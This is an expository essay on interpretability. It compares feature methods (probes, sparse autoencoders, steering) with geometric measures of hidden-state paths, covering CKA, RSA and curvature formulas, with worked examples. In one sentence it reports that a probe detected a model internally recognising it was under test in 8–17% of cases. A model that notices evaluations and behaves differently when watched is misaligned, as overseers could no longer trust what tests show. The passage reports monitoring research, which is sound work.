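# The geometry of evolving representations in language models, compared with the study of individual features

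## What is a model's internal representation, and how does it evolve?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To make each prediction, it computes many long lists of numbers, which are its internal representation of the text. No programmer chose these numbers, and nobody can read their meaning directly. Interpretability is the field that studies what they encode and how the model uses them. Its most popular methods look for features, single elements that each stand for one concept. Another line of work studies the geometry of the same lists, examining how far they move as the model processes a text, how sharply their path turns, and what surface it stays on.

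### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of similar layers. Given the text "The train leaves on Monday", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If each word is one token, there are five. A table called the embedding then assigns each token a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a thousand-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map, so researchers can speak of distances, angles and curves inside a model.

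The five vectors now pass through the layers. A layer does not replace a vector. It computes an update and adds it, a rule that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write as

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

The hidden state h(l) is the vector for one token at layer l. Each layer computes an output F and adds it to the hidden state. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Anything a layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it.

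The update has two parts. In these models, attention first brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A small network called the MLP then processes each token's vector separately. The vector for "Monday" starts as a table entry that is the same wherever the word occurs. After some layers of attention, it can also carry information from earlier words, such as that a train is leaving.

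After its final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (*RomanLens*, 2025). For example, in a three-word vocabulary with scores of 2 for "at", 1 for "morning" and −3 for "banana", the probabilities are about 73%, 27% and 0.5%.

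The hidden states of a run form a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer. Llama-3.1-8B, which appears repeatedly in this literature, has 32 layers. With an extra row for the starting vectors, our five-word sentence fills 5 × 33 = 165 cells. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, a sixth word would add a column and leave the first five unchanged.

### Down the layers, along the text, over training

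A layer path is the sequence of states that a single token passes through from the first layer to the last. The logit lens examines this path by applying the unembedding matrix early, to a state from a middle layer, to see which word it predicts. This method works tolerably on some models and badly on others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from it before layer 21. They therefore fitted a correction for each layer (a matrix and a constant shift) that brings the early prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. With this "tuned lens", predictions tended to improve from layer to layer and converge smoothly on the final output.

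Measuring the path of a token's state through the layers may require a correction, because a model may encode the same content differently at different depths. Part of the distance between the token's state at layer 5 and its state at layer 25 may therefore reflect a change in encoding rather than content. Single coordinates can also distort the measurement. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two dimensions whose variation far exceeds that of all the others.

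A token path runs along one row, from left to right, through the states of successive tokens at the same layer. Researchers often take one state per sentence or per step of reasoning, which gives a coarser path of the same kind. The difference between two successive states on either a layer path or a token path is called a displacement. On a layer path, the displacement is F, which the model computed and added. On a token path, the researcher gets the displacement by subtracting one state from the next. The model computes the states for "on" and "Monday" in two columns, which share some information through attention, but no operation turns the first state into the second. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the shape of a token path plays any part in the computation.

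The third kind of change happens during training, which updates the weights that stay fixed during a single run. The same cell of the grid for the same sentence therefore holds different numbers after a billion tokens of training text than after a hundred billion. Researchers study this with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, from 1 billion to 286 billion tokens, and finds that early features which respond to particular tokens give way to detectors of grammatical categories. Some of this reorganisation continued after the model's accuracy had stopped rising. Other concepts settle sooner; according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a flat boundary can already separate concepts related to trustworthiness early in pre-training.

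### Concepts as directions

The study of features begins with the old observation that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" and adding the result to "king" gives a vector near "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" acts as a direction for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such arithmetic is less reliable than its fame suggests. With one set of word vectors, it solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

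If a concept is a direction, a linear probe can read it. A probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The standard example is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues tried to read the state of the board from the model's hidden states. Probes for "black" and "white" discs were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, were 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers. The hidden states had contained the information all along, but the first probes used the wrong categories. Probes also have practical uses. Anthropic applied one to its model Claude Mythos Preview to detect internal signs that the model had identified a test as a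 test, and the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the resulting rate as 8–17%.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction vector to its hidden states during a run. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes the usual way to find such a direction. For truthfulness, researchers average the hidden states for some true statements, subtract the average for similar false ones, and treat the difference as the direction. In the best-known case of steering, researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

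All of this rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) separates into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that a hidden state is a sparse sum of such representations, meaning that only a few are active at once. The hidden state is then h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, where each d is a concept's direction, each x is that concept's strength in the current text, and most of the x's are zero.

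Researchers disagree about how much of the linear representation hypothesis to accept. The strong form, that all features are directions, has counterexamples. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to deny but also hard to falsify. Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that use the phrase up to December 2025, 447 of them from 2025, and object that many assume the hypothesis to justify their tools. They argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and data, and the Othello probes support their argument.

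### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model that writes about chemistry, cricket and tax law presumably needs many more concepts than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts in the sum above by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, perpendicular.

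Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When they were rare, it stored more of them, with some interference. If five directions are spread evenly in a plane, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, on each neighbour. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes these false readings, as long as the features seldom occur together. The trade-off between extra features and interference is much better in high dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout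 must be able to recover each of them.

Superposition limits older methods for decomposing hidden states. For example, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of states varies most, but it cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives this as a key reason the field turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

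A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with a list of directions, many more than the hidden state has dimensions. Its first half assigns a strength to every direction and sets negative strengths to zero. Its second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training pushes this sum towards the original hidden state and penalises the number of non-zero strengths, so the network learns to approximate each state using only a few directions. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. One early SAE, trained on the small model Pythia-70M, learned a direction that responds to words beginning with "w".

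### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts, such as the days of the week, are hard to represent along a line, because Sunday would be as far as possible from Monday even though Monday comes right after it. Engels and colleagues searched for groups of related SAE directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the seven days on a circle, in calendar order. A circle is a simple manifold, which here means a curve or curved surface that a set of hidden states lies on or near. Day number a (from 0 to 6) is roughly at the point (cos 2πa/7, sin 2πa/7) in a plane, so the concept needs two dimensions of the hidden state, although a single number, the angle, is enough to identify the day.

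Mistral 7B also uses the circle of weekdays to do arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 problems such as "Two days from Monday is", and it solved 31. They then changed the position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire hidden state from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about the 7 expected from guessing, so a model can evidently contain a shape without using it for the task.

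*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to statistics of the text, with months as the main example. How often two months occur near each other depends only on the interval between them. If these frequencies are suitably normalised and arranged in a 12 × 12 table, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The principal components of such a table are sine and cosine waves, and simple word-embedding models learn exactly these components as coordinates. Plotted against each other, the slowest sine and cosine trace a circle. The circle remained even when every sentence containing two months was removed, because many other words vary with the season and place the months in the same order.

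There is only limited evidence that the stretch between Monday and Tuesday means something like Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifted the state towards Tuesday, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea more rigorously and it mostly failed. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, against 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the state along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted for a train. When they moved the state steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output stayed nearly constant around each day and then changed abruptly on the way to the next. Weekdays in ordinary web text fell into seven clusters with gaps between them. The calendar order is real, but the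 continuous ring is a curve that researchers drew through seven points. The same doubt about what lies between the points applies to any manifold fitted to only a few states.

The circle is also largely compatible with the study of features. It lies in a plane inside the hidden state, and Engels and colleagues treat it as a single feature with two dimensions. But it describes states collected from many separate texts in no particular order, whereas a path has an order. For example, the row of the grid at layer 20 for "The train leaves on Monday" contains five states. Researchers use a probe or an SAE to identify what is in each state separately, while the geometric approach measures the shape of the whole series. Shuffling the five states would leave the results for each state unchanged, but it would generally change the length of the path and the sharpness of its turns.

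## What can a description by features not show?

Suppose a model passes through four hidden states that lie on a straight line, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the order 0-1-2-3, the path has length 3 and never turns. In the order 0-2-1-3, the steps have lengths 2, 1 and 2, so the path has length 5, and it reverses direction twice. A probe that reads the position from each state gives an average of 1.5 for both orders. Any other readout that treats each state separately and then averages also gives the same result for both, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. The difference between the first and last states is also the same, 3 in both cases.

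This argument is sound, but it counts against averaging rather than against features. A researcher who keeps the probe's four readings in order can distinguish 0, 1, 2, 3 from 0, 2, 1, 3. A single state can also carry information about order, because attention has already mixed in material from earlier tokens. *Curved Inference* (Manson, 2025) objects that interpretability methods tend to examine discrete components or single layers, but this objection concerns how researchers usually apply the methods rather than what the methods can do.

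Keeping the order of displacements can help a classifier recognise correct answers. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier that used this order and one that ignored it. On unfamiliar datasets, the first scored 79.3% and the second 73.2%. Geometric studies can discard order too. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) average the states of all tokens at each layer before they measure anything. This keeps the order of the layers, but swapping the states of two tokens within a layer would not affect the measurements.

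Pandey and colleagues also shuffled the layers as a control and report that their effects vanished. This test is fairly easy to pass, because neighbouring states in a residual stream tend to be close together even in an untrained network, so shuffling them will usually lengthen the path. Their comparison with an untrained network of the same architecture is more informative, because it separates what the model learned from what any running sum would produce.

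### Distances survive a rotation

Comparing two models feature by feature is also difficult because, as *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) points out, the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence. Two copies of one architecture, trained from different random starting weights, may use quite different directions for the same concept. A probe fitted to one copy is then useless on the other until someone works out which directions correspond.

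Distances and angles avoid this difficulty if the two spaces differ only by a rotation. A rotation multiplies every state by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity, so the dot product of two states a and b stays the same:

(Qa)·(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = a·b

Lengths, distances and angles all follow from dot products, so they also stay the same. For example, the points (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 5 apart. A 90-degree rotation moves them to (0, 3) and (−4, 0). They are still 5 apart, but a probe that reads the first coordinate now returns 0 and −4 instead of 3 and 0. A path also keeps its length and the angle of each bend.

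Stretching the space, however, can change the shape of a path. For example, a path that goes one step right and then one step up turns by 90 degrees. If we double all distances along the diagonal between those two directions, the turn shrinks to 53 degrees. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, note that a network can stretch its states along some directions and undo the stretch in the weights of the next layer, leaving its output unchanged. Two networks could therefore compute the same function but have paths of different curvature.

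Any measurement of shape depends on how we define distance. Manson defines it explicitly, multiplying each displacement by the unembedding matrix before measuring it, so that the size of a step reflects how much it would change the scores of the possible next tokens. That is reasonable if we care about the model's output, but it gives little weight to changes that only later layers will use.

### RSA and CKA, step by step

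Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, individuals and species. To compare two language models, a researcher gives both the same list of texts and records one hidden state per text. They then compute the distance between every pair of states within each model, which gives one square table per model, and correlate the two tables. If both models place "train" near "bus" and far from "banana", the correlation will be high, even if the three words are in different parts of each model's space.

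Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought into the comparison of neural networks, works similarly but uses dot products in place of distances:

1. Give the same n texts to both models. Stack the resulting states in two tables, X and Y, with one row per text. The rows of X and Y may have different lengths, so the models need not be equally wide.
2. Subtract the mean of each column from its entries, which moves the centre of each cloud of states to zero.
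3. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of the states for texts i and j in the first model, and L holds the same for the second.
4. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine of the angle between K and L, treated as two long vectors. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating a model's states or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it. Suppose one model places three texts at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and another places them at 0, 0 and 3. After centring, the positions are −1, 0, 1 and −1, −1, 2. The products of matching entries in K and L add up to 9, and the two vectors have lengths 2 and 6, so CKA is 9/(2 × 6) = 0.75.

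Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. This was the case 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and at most 15.1% with variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that largely ignores how far each direction is stretched. On transformers, the gap between the measures nearly disappeared, and all of them did better than chance. Researchers can also use CKA to compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints, and *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) applies it to representations as they change during training.

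However, neither RSA nor CKA measures a path. If we list the same texts in a different order for both models, the rows and columns of both tables are reordered in the same way, so the score stays the same. RSA and CKA support the claim that we can use geometry to compare models without matching their features, but their scores do not depend on order, and neither does the result of an averaged probe. To recover a path from a table of distances, we also need the order of the states. The length of the path is then the sum of the distances between successive states, and we can calculate its turns from the triangles that successive states form.

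### When similarity scores mislead

A CKA score can be low for two representations that are nearly identical. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied the states of an image classifier and moved one point in the copy. The score could drop sharply even though there were tens of thousands of points, but only if the point moved far. In another test, they generated two separate clusters of 10,000 points each and shifted one cluster as a block. CKA fell below 0.2 even though every point kept its neighbours.

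This happens because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the states vary most. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions vary far more than all the others and would probably dominate the score. The weighting can also hide the loss of a feature that matters to the model but varies little. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing low-variance directions barely changed CKA but made probes significantly less accurate.

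Davari and colleagues also trained a network to reproduce chosen patterns in its map of CKA scores between layers. The map came to resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, while accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit the measure, but the experiment shows that we can infer little about what a network does from its CKA map. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) finds that no measure is consistently best at tracking differences in behaviour.

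Model size also distorts the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated sets of states rises with the ratio of dimensions to texts. For random noise with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 texts, the formula gives about 0.8. RSA has a similar problem. Depth can also inflate the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two models with 32 layers each require 1,024 comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

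The correction is to shuffle which text goes with which state in one of the models, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. Only the part of the real score above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores counts. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffled score is also a maximum over layers.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of language and image models on 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. By chance, only about 1% of these neighbours would overlap, however wide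 the models are.

This result weakens the case for comparing models by the lengths and angles in their representations. Gröger and colleagues found increasing agreement between the models on which items are neighbours, but no such agreement on how far apart the items are. If two models' spaces differ by more than a rotation and a change of scale, paths of length 5 in each need not have anything in common. Two language models trained on similar text may well share more than a language model and an image model do, but a researcher would have to show that before comparing their paths.

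### Measuring before naming

Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of. Pandey and colleagues use this limitation as the main argument for their approach. Researchers can compute the length of a path or the angle of a turn without labels, and an unexpected turn may point to something nobody knew to look for.

This argument is convincing against probes but much weaker against feature methods in general. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish concept-based interpretability, which starts from a concept and looks for its place in the network, from reverse engineering, which first takes the network apart and then tries to describe the parts. Sparse autoencoders are a reverse engineering method. Methods that don't study geometry can also produce surprises. For example, one small transformer had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) using a Fourier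 transform, a strategy that its investigators understood only in retrospect.

Researchers also bring concepts into geometric studies when they choose the texts. Pandey and colleagues wrote 150 prompts in five families, such as lexical variations, analogies and multi-step reasoning, and stated in advance what they expected from each. They could measure the angles without labels, but they needed the families to conclude that reasoning produced sharper turns than rewording. A measure of shape still has the advantage that, unlike an SAE, it does not assume the state is a sparse sum of directions, but someone has to interpret the number it gives.

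### If the record of features were complete

A defender of feature methods can go further and deny that geometry contains anything new. Suppose an SAE rebuilt every hidden state exactly, and we kept the strengths of all its features at each step, in order. Write D for the table whose columns are the feature directions and x(t) for the list of strengths at step t. Then h(t) = D x(t), and the displacement is

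h(t+1) − h(t) = D (x(t+1) − x(t))

D and the ordered lists are enough to compute all of the path's geometry, including the length of each step, the angle between two steps and the number of dimensions that the path fills.

I think we must grant this, with one qualification about what the record has to contain.

Feature strengths alone don't determine the distances between states, because those distances also depend on the angles between the feature directions. If one feature of strength 1 switches off while another of strength 1 switches on, the state moves by 1.41 when their directions are perpendicular. It moves by 1.18 when the directions are 72 degrees apart, as neighbouring directions are in the five-feature toy network.

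CKA illustrates how close the two descriptions are. Kornblith and colleagues show that the sum in its numerator is the same whether we compare the texts pair by pair or compare every coordinate of one model with every coordinate of the other. The ordered hidden states also contain everything that a probe or an SAE could extract from them. The two approaches start from the same grid of numbers but differ in what they summarise. A feature record keeps the identity of each concept but needs a very long list for every token, while a length or an angle compresses a whole series into one number and discards the identities.

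Unlike the perfect SAE in this argument, real SAEs rebuild each state only approximately, and some break a curved surface into many separate features. Small errors matter more for displacements than for states. If an SAE misses each of two successive states by 2 units, in unrelated directions, the error in the displacement is about 2.8 units. That is tolerable if the state moved by 30 units, but if it moved by only 3, the error is almost as large as the movement. It is safer to measure small movements using the original states.

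### Which concept, and which component?

Geometric measures such as length stay the same under rotation, which makes them useful for comparing models but means they cannot show which way the hidden state moved. A length of 3 could describe a step from Monday towards Tuesday or one from English towards French. To tell these steps apart, a researcher needs a direction with a known meaning, which is a feature. Steering needs one too, because a researcher cannot add "more curvature" to a hidden state without choosing a direction in which to bend the path.

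The shape of a path also does not identify the component that caused a change. Each displacement on a layer path is the sum of what attention and the MLP added, and the sum alone does not reveal the two parts. If attention adds a vector of length 3 and the MLP one of length 4, the state moves by 5 when the vectors are perpendicular and by 1 when they point in opposite directions. Damirchi and colleagues leave open which mechanisms make the paths of wrong answers diverge, and propose intervening on individual attention heads and MLPs to find out. Attribution is even harder on a token path, because no single component turns one token's state into the next.

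| Question | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Does this state encode that the text is in French? | A linear probe trained on French and other texts |
| Which concepts that nobody has listed are active at this token? | A sparse autoencoder, followed by interpretation of its features |
| Does pushing the state towards "true" change the answer? | Steering along a feature direction |
| How far did the state for "Monday" move between layers 10 and 20? | The length of the layer path |
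| Did the states double back as the text went on? | Turning angles along the token path |
| Do two models treat the same texts as similar? | Shared neighbours or CKA, corrected by shuffling |
| Which attention head caused a sharp turn? | Interventions on individual heads, with the turn as the outcome |
| What changed at the turn? | Both: geometry to locate it, features to identify the concepts |

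## How is the shape of a path measured?

Suppose a path of three hidden states in two dimensions runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 1), going one unit to the right and then diagonally upwards. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, but the formulas below work the same way for them, on both layer paths and token paths. The main difficulty is that researchers use "curvature" for several formulas, which can rank the same paths differently by how much they bend.

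### How far the state moves

The displacement at step t is Δₜ = hₜ₊₁ − hₜ. In the example, the two displacements are (1, 0) and (1, 1). They don't depend on where the path lies, so adding (100, 100) to all three states doesn't change them. Damirchi and colleagues use displacements because much of a hidden state persists from one layer to the next, including information about which token it belongs to, and subtraction removes most of this shared content.

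The speed is the length of a displacement, ‖Δₜ‖, which is 1 for the first step and 1.41 for the second. Damirchi and colleagues call it velocity, and Manson calls it salience. Speed does not depend on direction, so the second step's speed would still be 1.41 if it had gone straight on or straight back over the same distance.

Arc length is the sum of the speeds, here 2.41. It also ignores turns, and it depends on how often we sample the path. If we leave out the middle state, the length falls to 2.24, the direct distance from (0, 0) to (2, 1). We therefore can't compare the length of a path that has one state per token with the length of a path that has one state per sentence.

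Dividing the end-to-end distance by the arc length gives the straightness ratio:

‖h_last − h_first‖ / Σ‖Δₜ‖ = 2.24 / 2.41 = 0.93

The ratio is 1 for a straight path and 0 for a path that ends where it began. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) calls it directness, while *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses the inverse, arc length over end-to-end distance, which is 1.08 here. Enlarging the path changes neither version. The ratio also doesn't show where or how often a path bends. Two steps right followed by two steps up give a ratio of 0.71, and so does a staircase of right, up, right, up, although the first path has one corner and the second has three.

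*Beyond Scalars* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the end-to-end distance by the number of steps instead of the arc length. This gives 1.12 for the example and 11.2 for the same path enlarged tenfold, so the paper's measure of "progress" depends on both directness and step size.

### How sharply it turns

The turning angle at a state is the angle between the displacement that arrives there and the one that leaves:

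θ = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) )

With u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), the dot product is 1, the lengths are 1 and 1.41, and the cosine is 0.71, so the path turns by 45 degrees. The angle does not depend on the lengths of the two steps, so a reversal during a tiny, meaningless wobble counts as much as a reversal between two long steps. Averaging over several turns reduces this noise. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the last three turns at each token, which requires five successive states. Longer windows did not improve its predictions.

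Menger curvature takes length into account. Three points that don't lie on a line determine a circle, and the Menger curvature is 1 divided by its radius. A tight bend fits a small circle and gets a high value. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, write it in terms of the turning angle:

c = 2 sin θ / ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ₋₁‖

In the example, the Menger curvature is 2 × 0.71 / 2.24 = 0.63, so the circle has a radius of 1.58. If we move the last point further along the same diagonal, to (3, 2), the angle is still 45 degrees but the curvature falls to 0.39. Zhou and colleagues prefer Menger curvature to a plain cosine because it distinguishes paths that have the same angle but different step lengths.

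Menger curvature's sensitivity to length is a problem when paths differ in size. If we enlarge the example tenfold, to (0, 0), (10, 0) and (20, 10), the angle stays at 45 degrees but the Menger curvature falls to 0.063. Hidden states usually grow with depth, because every layer adds to the running sum. So the Menger curvature of a token path can fall from layer to layer while every angle stays the same, and a researcher could mistake this for straightening.

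*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) removes the effect of size by rescaling every step to length 1 before it computes the Menger curvature. The curvature then equals 2 sin(θ/2), which depends only on the turning angle θ and rises with it. At any single corner, the curvature therefore adds no information to the turning angle, although the paper presents it as a complement. Zhou and colleagues instead correlate the series of curvature values from two paths, and this correlation doesn't change if one path is ten times larger than the other.

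Menger curvature also can't detect when a path doubles back along a line, because Zhou and colleagues set it to zero whenever the three points lie on a line. The path 0-2-1-3 from the previous section reverses direction twice. The turning angle is 180 degrees at each reversal, but the Menger curvature is zero, as it is for the straight path 0-1-2-3.

### Curvature from differences

A third family of formulas comes from the calculus of smooth curves. It uses a velocity vector v, the rate at which the position changes, and an acceleration vector a, the rate at which the velocity changes:

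κ = √( ‖v‖²‖a‖² − (v·a)² ) / ‖v‖³

The numerator includes only the part of the acceleration perpendicular to the velocity, since speeding up along a straight line does not bend the path. A hidden-state path consists of separate points, so researchers must estimate v and a from the differences between them, and the choice of estimate affects the result. Jiang and colleagues use the first displacement as the velocity and the change between displacements as the acceleration. In the example, v = (1, 0) and a = (0, 1), so κ = 1. Their formula gives 0.35 for the same three points in reverse order. Manson calculates the velocity from the two outer points, so the curvature is the same in either direction. With equally spaced layers, it is 0.72.

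All versions of κ shrink when the path grows. Making a path ten times larger multiplies the numerator by 100 and the denominator by 1,000, so κ falls tenfold. The measure used by Jiang and colleagues therefore depends on scale, although they state that dividing by the cube of the speed prevents this. For a model whose hidden states have larger magnitudes, their formulas would give more progress and less curvature even if the paths had the same shape. Jiang and colleagues associate this pattern with correct reasoning.

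The same arithmetic affects two of Manson's results. The average curvature for neutral prompts was 0.074 in LLaMA3.2-3b and 0.000037 in Gemma3-1b, about 2,000 times smaller, and Manson concludes that Gemma's paths bend only mildly. But emotionally or morally loaded wording changed the speed by thousands of units in Gemma and by about 7 to 11 in LLaMA. Gemma's steps are evidently much larger, which could account for much of the gap in curvature.

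Manson also found that prompts with higher speed had lower curvature, with correlations of −0.89 in LLaMA and −0.56 in Gemma, and suggested that the models trade off distance moved against change in direction. But the curvature formula divides by speed, so the correlation would be negative even if every prompt produced the same angles. Manson's curvature measure, κ, had little correlation with a measure based on angles (−0.01 and −0.28), so findings about one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

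### One word, opposite quantities

Damirchi and colleagues define "directional curvature" as the cosine of the turning angle. The cosine is 1 when the path goes straight on and −1 when it reverses, so a high value means a straight path, but they describe high values as abrupt changes of direction. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine, which increases as the turn gets sharper.

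Damirchi and colleagues also define a "kinematic curvature", ‖a‖/‖v‖², which includes acceleration along the direction of motion. So it is positive for a path through the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line, which speeds up without turning.

| What "curvature" means | Example path | Enlarged tenfold | Straight on | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning angle | 45° | 45° | 0° | 180° |
| Cosine of the angle | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | −1 |
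| Cosine distance | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 2 |
| Menger curvature | 0.63 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| Menger curvature, steps scaled to length 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 | approaches 2 |
| κ, velocity from the first step | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| κ, velocity from the outer points | 0.72 | 0.072 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros under "Reversal" assume that the path does not return exactly to its starting point, where some of these formulas are undefined.

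### Choosing a ruler

So far, a distance of 1 has counted the same in every direction. In a real model, a few outlying coordinates, like the two in Pythia 12B, can dominate every length and angle. Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary distance may then measure little besides these outliers, which need not have much effect on what the model predicts. They therefore adopt Manson's output-weighted distance:

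‖x‖_G = √(xᵀGx), with G = UᵀU

Here U is the unembedding matrix, so ‖x‖_G is the length of Ux. To compute angles, we replace every dot product u·v in the usual formula with uᵀGv.

Suppose that moving along the second coordinate changes the scores three times as much as moving along the first. Then U = diag(1, 3) and G = diag(1, 9), where "diag" lists the diagonal entries of a matrix that is zero elsewhere. The second displacement, (1, 1), now has length √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, while uᵀGv is still 1. The cosine falls to 0.32 and the angle of the turn grows from 45 to about 72 degrees, which indicates a sharper bend. But the Menger curvature falls from 0.63 to 0.53, indicating a gentler bend, because measuring with G also lengthens the path.

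A movement measured with UᵀU does not always reflect a change in the model's probabilities, although Jiang and colleagues say it does. The softmax function gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount, so scores of 2, 1 and −3 are equivalent to scores of 12, 11 and 7. Measured with UᵀU, the movement between them is still large. Subtracting the average row of U from every row before computing G removes this error.

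This ruler has a more serious problem in the middle layers, because it relies on the same readout as the logit lens. Where the logit lens fails, as it does through much of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the distance is hard to interpret too. The problem affects Manson's layer paths much more than the token paths of Jiang and colleagues, who use only the final layer. For layer paths, I would trust a bend more if it appeared under both rulers.

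### What chance would produce

In thousands of dimensions, a turn of 80 degrees is straighter than expected by chance. In a random walk, each displacement points in a random direction unrelated to the one before. *Random Walks in the High-Dimensional Limit I* (2022) restates the standard result that the angle between two such directions approaches 90 degrees as the number of dimensions grows. The cosine of this angle averages zero, with a typical deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. For d = 4,096, the cosine typically deviates by 1/64, which corresponds to an angle about 0.9 degrees from a right angle, so nearly all turns are within 2 degrees of a right angle.

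The baseline is different if the states themselves are unrelated, as if we drew each one separately from the same cloud. Put the centre of the cloud at zero, and let each state have length r. In high dimensions, any two of them are nearly perpendicular, so their dot product is about 0. For three successive states x, y and z:

- The displacements are u = y − x and v = z − y.
- Their dot product is y·z − y·y − x·z + x·y ≈ −r².
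- Each has a squared length of about 2r².
- The cosine is therefore −r²/2r² = −1/2, which gives a turn of 120 degrees.

The three points are equally far apart, so they form an equilateral triangle. Someone walking around it turns 120 degrees at each corner.

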